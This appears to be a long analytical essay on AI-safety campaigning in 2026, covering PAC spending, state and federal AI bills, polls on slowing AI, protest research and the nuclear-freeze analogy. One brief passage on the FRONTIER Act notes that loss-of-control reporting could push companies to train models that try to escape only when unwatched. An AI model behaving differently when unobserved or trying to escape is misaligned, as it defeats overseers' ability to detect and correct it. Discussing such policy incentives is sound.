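Leading the Future spent less and won more often, 85% of the time against 59%, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that its general election candidates were largely in safe seats. When it took a risk, it often lost. It and an allied committee spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans had a terrible year generally, so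 her defeat is weak evidence about the politics of AI.

Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan after the group spent $8 million against him. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Public First spent $15 million on his side, so he can't have lost simply because the industry outspent his supporters. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, both won seats in the House of Representatives. A state legislator considering an AI bill has therefore seen one author of such a law lose and two win.

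The Bores race also seems to have cost Leading the Future money. The network started with $140 million in commitments, and in August Common Dreams (2026) cited a projection that it would spend $200 million. After the primary, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. If the objections were the reason, employees at one company deprived the network of nearly half as much money as it is known to have spent.

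Campaigners who want a pause can't count on Public First's money, though. The group backs more government oversight, but Scripps News reports that half of the $80 million it had raised came from Anthropic, one of the companies these campaigners want to stop. Both totals also exclude the more than $445 million that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put into the election.

### What the laws require

The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

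| Measure | Status | Could it stop a training run? | Known part of activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | AI safety groups sponsored it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | AI safety groups lobbied for it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | No | Little on record |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | In committee, under revision | Yes, in an emergency | One group campaigned against overriding state laws |
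| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | No | None on record |
| British frontier AI law | No government bill | – | ControlAI's supporters proposed their own |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | No, but it can keep a model off the market | The Future of Life Institute lobbied to cover these models |

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The fine is up to $1 million per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, near the end of Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic, which had already endorsed the bill. Encode, a youth-led group, and the Secure AI Project helped to promote the bill by lobbying the legislature. There is no sign that the hunger strike made any difference.

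Lawmakers in California and New York had first tried to pass stronger laws. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a similar ban, but the version of the law that takes effect in January leaves it out.

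The laws that survived have a low concession cost, Luders's term for what a target loses by giving in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish their safety rules, so California's law largely held them to that promise. The law is still an improvement, because Anthropic could drop its pause commitment without penalty but can't legally stop publishing its safety plans. However, the laws that survived don't show that a legislature would pass one that the companies expected to cost them billions.

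### The fight over overriding state laws

The technology industry prefers one national rule to fifty state ones. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting definitions and duties are hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI.

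Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to block them through the annual defence bill also failed. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

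Colorado's 2024 AI Act was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the state backed down before any court had ruled. The governor signed a replacement in May 2026. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

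In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts asking Trahan to oppose such an override (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The group's president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First. In November, Trahan announced that a revised bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The advertisements may have influenced her, but unions and senior Democrats had also rejected the draft, and her party had just won an election in which AI was a major issue.

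The bill she is revising, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety rules from the June draft. The July version would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the danger was imminent.

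A company that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million over 90 days. The hypothetical AI company in the earlier example would lose $8 billion by stopping for a year, or roughly $2 billion for 90 days, so it might prefer to pay the fines for a single violation. But wilful violations would also be crimes, which its executives would probably take more seriously.

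The emergency power would apply only to a model that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident, and only if the danger was imminent, so it would not give campaigners a general pause. Otherwise, outside auditors would check whether a company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That won't reassure people who fear extinction, since a company that expects its model to cure cancer could weigh enormous benefits against a small chance of disaster.

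The bill would also require companies to report incidents in which they lose control of a model. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, points out that this gives companies a reason to build models that don't try to escape. It also gives them a reason to train models to try to escape only when nobody is watching. Inspectors would see fewer reports in both cases.

Other bills would go further. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna plans to propose a ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation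 In The New Congress* (2026)).

All of these need more votes than the Democrats have. From January they will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most legislation requires, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. An industry trying to block a law therefore needs far fewer allies than campaigners trying to pass one.

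Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He uses the word loosely, but he still seems unlikely to sign a ban. He might sign a milder bill that overrode state laws, because he has asked Congress to override them. Trahan has agreed to leave stronger state laws alone, which makes her bill better for campaigners but gives him less reason to sign it.

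### Promises in Washington, powers in Brussels

Trump has relied on voluntary measures instead. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no provision for slowing down. The accord came within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for oversight, which are more likely causes than any protest.

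The British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the autumn of 2026, despite Labour's earlier promise. Its AI Security Institute tests new models but depends on the companies' cooperation.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and can restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it.

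However, these powers mainly cover models that companies put on the market. A company that used a new model only internally, for recursive self-improvement, could probably stay outside the Act.

The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for years to bring general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. They failed, but their resistance suggests that governments become more cautious about regulation once they have a promising AI company of their own.

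### State capitals or Congress

State legislatures are the better choice for campaigners who want disclosure and audits soon. They have already passed such laws, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA asked him to veto it. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November. State laws can shape federal ones too. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a law firm's view that the June draft drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws.

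Congress could still override the states, and a state may back down when threatened with a lawsuit, as Colorado did. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had to withdraw his own AI safety bill in 2026. He strongly opposes a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division is sensible, because a company could avoid an Illinois ban on recursive self-improvement without moving its head office.

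California could do more than other states because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. It could send inspectors to their offices and forbid particular kinds of research there. The companies might move that work to Texas, but they would have to persuade hundreds of researchers to go with them. Elliot Callender's request that Californians phone their governor is therefore more practical than some of his other demands.

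Anyone who wants a national halt has to persuade Congress eventually. Until Trump leaves office in January 2029, the most useful federal work is probably to protect state laws, win Republican support for emergency powers and prepare a stronger bill. Campaigners could start with the more than two dozen House members from both parties who joined a new AI safety caucus in November. But this timetable is a serious reason for people who expect superintelligence before 2029 to press the companies as well.

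### Countries without a frontier company

A legislature abroad can't stop an American training run, but it can threaten to shut the company out of its market. Suppose Europeans supply a fifth of the invented company's $30 billion in revenue. Losing Europe would cost it $6 billion, while stopping for a year would cost $8 billion, so it would rather leave Europe than stop. But it would accept audits, or even a three-month delay costing about $2 billion. A country that supplied 4% of its revenue could threaten only a $1.2 billion loss, and would have to ask for much less.

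Campaigners have reasons to press lawmakers in such countries besides the countries' markets. These lawmakers can urge their own governments to work for a treaty, and Germany and Canada have already backed Stubb and Støre's call for control of frontier AI. The Dutch parliament has unusual influence through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. A country can also write a law that others copy, as Congress may copy the states. New York and Illinois wrote their laws even though none of the four companies that campaigners usually press is headquartered in either state.

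The case against is that, so far, only laws that required countries to give up fairly little have spread this way. A small country that banned superintelligence would set an example, but American lawmakers would know that it had given up little. Its government would also have to consider how the United States might react, since Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Campaigners who lobby a distant parliament also have less time for the legislatures that could order a company to stop.

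DeepMind has its head office in London, so Parliament could restrict what the company's researchers do there, although Google could move some of the work to California. British campaigners therefore have better reasons to press their own lawmakers than campaigners in most of Europe do.

Volunteers can usually decide easily which country's politicians to lobby, because politicians listen mainly to their own constituents. The choice is harder for an organisation that can hire staff in several countries. In the spring of 2026, ControlAI had more people briefing politicians in Britain than in the United States, but its next employee would probably achieve more in Washington or Sacramento.

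## Whether public concern changes what politicians do

Most voters agree with activists who ask their representatives to slow AI down, but hardly any will vote on the issue. Pollsters in 2026 measured both support and salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act.

### Majorities for slowing down

In February, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News asked voters about the *use* of AI instead, and six in ten said it was moving too quickly, according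 to Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026).

Some of this variation comes from the answers people could choose. About a sixth of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, and 75% of those who picked a speed said "too quickly".

People can say AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular policy, and their answers to policy questions depend more on wording. In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully to manage risks or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). That result is encouraging for campaigners because the question mentioned China, but Fox didn't ask whether voters would accept falling behind. Gallup, working with SCSP, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, found that Americans want safety rules and also want their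 country to advance in AI. A politician could satisfy both groups of respondents without stopping any training runs.

The sponsor can matter too. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, includes one in which 77% of voters, and 75% of Republicans, said the government should do more to regulate AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey that also let people say the current level of regulation was about right. A quarter chose that answer, while 65% said the government had done too little. Among Republicans, 53% said it had done too little, which is the safer figure for anyone counting on Republican votes for a law.

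In response to another question in Public Citizen's collection, 76% of voters said they would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The question's wording includes an argument for saying yes.

Campaign groups have also commissioned polls on superintelligence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. Earlier that year YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favoured banning AI smarter than people. Most respondents had probably given superintelligence little thought beforehand, so these majorities might shrink once opponents explained the drawbacks of a ban.

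Fewer people worry about AI causing human extinction than about other dangers. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of many lost jobs, but 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third of the country is still a lot of people, and the same poll helps explain why they don't act on their concern more. While 57% said AI was bad for society, half said it was good for them personally.

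### Hardly anyone's first issue

Some pollsters measure salience by asking people to name a single issue. Gallup (2026) let people answer in their own words, while Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave them a list. The New York Times and Siena University asked people what would matter most to their vote, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026).

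Other pollsters ask about each issue separately, so people can call several important. Pew Research Center did this in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), as did the AP-NORC poll in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. Gallup did the same just before the midterms, and Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) gives AI's rank. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* includes NBC's exit poll.

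| Poll in 2026 | What people were asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July, 1,200 adults | Most important problem facing the country, in their own words | Under 0.5% named computers or technology |
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country, from a list of 16 | 1% |
| Times/Siena, September, 1,503 likely voters | Most important issue in deciding their vote | Under 1%, counting data centres |
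| Pew, published in October, registered voters | How important each of 16 issues was to their vote | 44% "very important", 11th of 16 |
| Gallup, October, 1,057 registered voters | How important each of 11 issues was to their vote | 10th of 11, counting data centres |
| AP-NORC, October, registered voters | What the next Congress should treat as a high priority | About 40% for new AI laws |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

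The results range from almost nobody to more than half, mainly because voters could choose only one issue as most important but could call any number major. In CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. Data centres, at 56% in NBC's poll, competed with many other major issues. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls.

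The Times/Siena poll ended on 13 September, when the warnings from inside the industry were only just reaching most people. El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos* suggested at the time that the situation had probably already changed. But in October, Pew and Gallup still found AI near the bottom of their lists of issues. The alarm in September led lawmakers to attend meetings and people to volunteer for PauseAI, but it did not make AI a leading issue for voters.

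Even a very small group can decide a close election. In the Times/Siena poll, eleven people, or 0.7% of the sample, said AI or data centres mattered most to them. If all such voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 1.5 percentage points. But a candidate has to know that these voters exist and what would win them over, and PauseAI gives this as its reason for organising them into a constituency.

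Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among the issues that mattered most to voters in November. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in the spring to pick the top three, 93% picked inflation and living costs, and 6% picked AI or data centres.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet, which gives campaigners an opening. In the Times/Siena poll, 42% trusted Republicans more on AI, 40% trusted Democrats more, and 18% had no preference, compared with only 3% on immigration. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks either party could gain if it convinced people that it had the right approach.

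### Data centres moved politicians

Public anger over data centres, though, clearly changed what politicians did. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that he and the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, changed their views abruptly as the backlash grew. Both still lost their elections. Abbott's opponent told voters that the halt was "in name only", and Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits after the announcement.

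Opposition to data centres rose from 42% to 63% between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that in November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres. The Cato Institute objects that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. The result is therefore less national than it sounds, but 40 wins out of 41 would be remarkable even in one state.

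It is less certain that data centres won seats. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo polled 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centres preferred the Democrat for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained after they allowed for party, ideology and demographics, but one survey of voting intentions can't show whether the issue changed anyone's mind. Saad (2026) observes in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats also called most issues more important than Republicans did. They would therefore probably have rated data centres highly whatever the candidates said.

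Abbott could change his position without believing anything about superintelligence. Opponents of data centres in the Times/Siena poll mostly cited water, the environment and their communities, and 18% cited a general distrust of AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). A data centre also has an address and needs a permit that a local official can refuse. Voters who fear a training run don't know whom to blame, because it has no address and needs no such permit.

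### When policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy had shifted. Where policy then changed as well, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and about 90% of the time when opinion had shifted by 20 points or more. Politicians sometimes lead opinion instead of following it, so the public did not cause all of this agreement.

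The 21-point rise in opposition to data centres is the kind of shift that Page and Shapiro found politicians rarely defy. Opinion on the speed of AI development has been much steadier. In August 2023, 72% of American voters told YouGov they preferred to slow it down, in a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute that Public Citizen includes. In March 2026, 66% of respondents told Ipsos that it needed to slow down. The questions differed, so support may not have fallen, but there has been no sharp rise for politicians to respond to.

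The salience of an issue, or how much attention the public pays to it, also matters. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 policies in all 50 states. State law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on salient issues. In a 2003 review of earlier studies, Paul Burstein found that opinion usually affected policy, and that the effect was stronger on salient issues.

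Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page are more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine-tenths of these proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed.

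Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the American government made it only about 43% of the time. American institutions offer many chances to block a bill, which favours AI companies over campaigners who want new laws.

Broad public support can fail to change the law, as a US Senate vote on gun sales showed in April 2013. Four months earlier, a gunman had murdered 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut, and about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted background checks on all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks got 54 votes and needed 60. Gun owners who opposed it were organised and had a long record of voting on the issue, while most of its supporters had no such record. The case gives AI campaigners a reason to doubt that a disaster would produce a law by itself.

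### Letters, crowds and blocked roads

Constituents can show politicians their concern by contacting them. In an experiment for *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose Michigan state legislators to receive phone calls from constituents who supported a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. That is a large effect for a few phone calls, but the bill didn't threaten a powerful industry. Calls would probably have less effect on support for a ban that cost AI companies billions.

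Protests can also change what politicians do, as Andreas Madestam and three other economists found in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On 15 April 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people away from some of them, so the researchers could compare places that differed mainly in the weather. Where it stayed dry and more people came, Republicans won more votes the following year, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. The rallies seem to have worked by recruiting people who then kept organising locally. However, the AI marches of 2026 were much smaller, drawing hundreds of people compared with the hundreds of thousands who attended the Tea Party rallies.

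Small groups are therefore tempted to do something more dramatic. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how the public reacts to this in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* (2017). In one experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that its members had marched peacefully, and others that they had committed crimes such as breaking into a testing laboratory. Average support was 3.07 for the peaceful march, compared with 2.60 and 2.62 for two levels of illegal protest. Participants who read about the illegal protests also identified less with the activists. Results were similar for protests supporting Black Lives Matter and opposing Donald Trump, whatever the participants' politics.

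Most of these questions were about the protesters, and people can dislike protesters and still agree with them. The experiments are also more relevant to StopAI's blockade of Anthropic's entrance than to Elliot Callender's fast outside it, because a hunger strike harms only the striker.

A radical group may even help a moderate one. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about animal rights or climate groups (*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, 2022). When one group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, participants supported a moderate group in the same movement more, because it seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

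The same thing seems to have happened outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic for several days on the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group that ran the Big Ask, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The increase is small, and other news that week could have contributed to it.

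PauseAI might benefit from StopAI in the same way, but only if people can tell them apart. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth, and its name sounds nothing like Just Stop Oil. A casual reader could easily mistake PauseAI, StopAI and Stop the AI Race for one organisation, and then the moderates would share the blame for what the radicals do. Something like this happened in April, when reporters linked the attack on Sam Altman's house to PauseAI's online chat.

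### The nuclear freeze

Campaigners often look to the 1980s for evidence of whether mass concern can stop an arms race. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, argues that they should copy the campaign for a nuclear freeze. It began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had opposed one weapon at a time, with technical arguments that bored most people. Forsberg expected a simple demand of both countries to win "overwhelming popular support".

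That November, activists put the idea on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, and 59% of voters approved it. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. Further referendums covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. Lovely describes a coalition of labour unions, retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities and supporters of balanced budgets. He cites Henry Maar's history of the movement for the claim that religious groups were its most important backers.

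Congress was slower to respond. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution, 204 to 202. It passed one in May 1983, 278 to 149, but only after adding a condition that the freeze would lapse if the two countries didn't soon agree on reductions. Three weeks later, the House voted for money to test the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate set the freeze aside in October. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

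The nuclear freeze resolution wouldn't have bound Reagan even if the Senate had passed it, so members of the House could vote for both the freeze and the missile. David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians took up the freeze in forms that required little of them, and that the movement weakened as they did so. In 1983 polls, an average of about 72% of respondents supported a freeze, similar to the share who support slowing AI. Support fell sharply when the question mentioned that the Soviet Union might cheat.

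The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, but their arms control policy changed a great deal. Reagan had come to office as a critic of arms control. In November 1981 he offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and in June 1982 his government opened talks on long-range weapons. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, 2,692 in all, and let each country inspect the other's sites.

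Historians disagree about how much of this the protesters caused. Lawrence Wittner gives them a great deal of credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had taken the freeze seriously as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also concludes that the movement helped push Reagan towards negotiations.

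Beth Fischer offers a different explanation in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). She dates the change to January 1984 and attributes it largely to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, which grew after a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Others emphasise the role of Gorbachev, whose agreement the treaty required.

These accounts can be combined. The movement is a good explanation for why Reagan started talking in 1982, when an election was coming and Congress was restless, but not for the 1987 treaty. By then the marches had dwindled and Gorbachev was making concessions that American protesters could not have extracted.

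The 1981 offer is the most useful part of the story for people who collect conditional promises from AI executives. Many American officials had expected Moscow to refuse it, and it helped allied governments answer enormous protests in Western Europe. Reagan had to give up nothing while the Soviet Union refused, but withdrawing the offer would have been very awkward once Gorbachev accepted the same basic terms.

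### Where AI differs from the arms race

Forsberg's demand closely resembles a pause in AI development. Both ask rivals to stop together, and people can understand them without technical knowledge. But the freeze movement wanted two governments to stop buying weapons for themselves, while private companies own the most powerful AI systems. Millions of people also use and like these companies' products, whereas they had no everyday use for missiles.

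The United States and the Soviet Union were also roughly equal in nuclear arms, and Reagan's officials complained that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. A freeze on AI now would instead preserve America's lead, so it should be easier to defend in Washington and harder for Beijing to accept. It would also be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but can't detect a training run.

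AI campaigners also have much less political support than the nuclear freeze campaign had. The freeze campaign began with a pamphlet, drew a million marchers just over two years later, and won a majority in the House in three years. AI campaigners have achieved nothing comparable in the three years since PauseAI's first protest. Reagan also privately wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, despite his talk of Soviet evil, whereas Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

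The freeze campaign used one cheap method that AI campaigners have barely tried, which was to put its proposal to voters in referendums. These were mostly advisory, but they showed politicians how many voters in their own districts supported a freeze, which no national poll could do. The 41 measures in November 2026 asked about data centres, so a politician can't tell from them how many of her voters want to stop the training of more powerful AI.

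## Pressing one target through another, and the order of targets

Indirect targeting means pressing one actor to move another. The nuclear freeze referendums, for example, could change weapons policy only by influencing Congress or the president. Soule found that campaigns against American companies often press the state as well, and Keck and Sikkink described activists who pressed their own governments through allies abroad.

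Campaigners who press one target through another have to persuade both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that volunteers who write to a company have a 2% chance of changing one of its practices. They have a 50% chance of getting lawmakers to write instead, and lawmakers who write have a 20% chance of changing the practice. The indirect route then has a 10% chance of working (0.5 × 0.2), five times that of writing directly. If the company cared little about those lawmakers and their chance were only 3%, the indirect route would have a 1.5% chance, and writing directly would be better.

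### A letter from 60 politicians

At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google promised to be open about how it tests its models and whether outsiders such as governments take part. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a safety report. It published a short report 22 days later and a fuller version on 28 April, which still didn't name the outside testers, according to TIME. A Google manager said the release was "experimental", but the company had already offered the model to all its free users.

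PauseAI volunteers emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign a letter of complaint to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK published the letter on 29 August with the names of 60 politicians, and three more signed later. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say who tests each model and when.

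The volunteers lobbied politicians to put pressure on DeepMind. Joseph Miller, who runs the British chapter, told TIME that he had chosen DeepMind because its headquarters were nearby, in London. He also wanted the government to act, saying that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and calling for "real regulation".

DeepMind replied that it was keeping its promises. A spokesperson said that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. The company had not answered an earlier press question about this, so the campaign at least got it to disclose the timing.

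Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* says the company gave the institute early access, and names three outside companies that assessed the model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview", but thezvi notes that the safety results came out at the same time instead of a month later. In practice, Google was doing much of what the politicians had asked for, but not all of it. thezvi complained that the safety documents still didn't name the outside testers, and there is no sign of the timetable.

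da Rui and Fournes point out that the institute got early access a couple of months after the letter, but they don't claim to have proved a connection. Critics had been complaining since the spring, and DeepMind was also building a closer relationship with the institute. Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with it on 11 December. The letter probably helped, because it asked for something cheap from a company that wants to be on good terms with the British government. Nobody should expect 60 signatures to do the same for a demand that DeepMind stop training.

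The letter also brought PauseAI useful contacts. Several of the MPs who signed it spoke that December in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI's British chapter had helped organise. Having signed on to a small request, they were now discussing a larger one, though the government still hasn't introduced a bill.

Hassabis has since tried indirect pressure himself. He can't slow down his rivals, but the American watchdog he proposed in July 2026 could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

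### A sit-in at a lobbying office

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students gathered at OpenAI's new lobbying office, a few blocks from the White House, and some occupied the lobby. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that the occupation lasted two hours, and police arrested 13 people. Beforehand, the Sunrise Movement, the Young Democratic Socialists of America and a group called QuitGPT had held a training session on organising students against technology companies.

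The students who sat in OpenAI's lobby mainly wanted to influence elected officials. Some held signs that read "OpenAI Bought My Senator". Common Dreams reports that organisers were holding actions in more than 20 states to demand that politicians "Dump Big Tech".

This could work if it made AI money embarrassing to accept. A donation helps a senator only if it wins her more votes than she loses by taking it. But voters can't hold it against her unless they know she took the money, and the slogan didn't name anyone. Congress was also in its August recess, so the sit-in probably interrupted few meetings with lawmakers, and the actions in the states had a better chance of reaching them.

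Four days later, protesters dressed as rogue AI agents entered the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). The protests continued, but no politician is on record as refusing AI money because of the sit-in. OpenAI's employees may have had more effect, if their objections led Greg Brockman to withdraw his planned donation. In November many Democrats did well by campaigning against Big Tech, though many others besides these students had been urging them to.

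Raya Gupta, a student organiser, told Common Dreams that her generation had no guarantee of jobs, clean drinking water or any say in politics. She did not mention extinction. A senator could satisfy her by returning a donation and voting for limits on data centres, without delaying the training of OpenAI's next model.

### A march to City Hall

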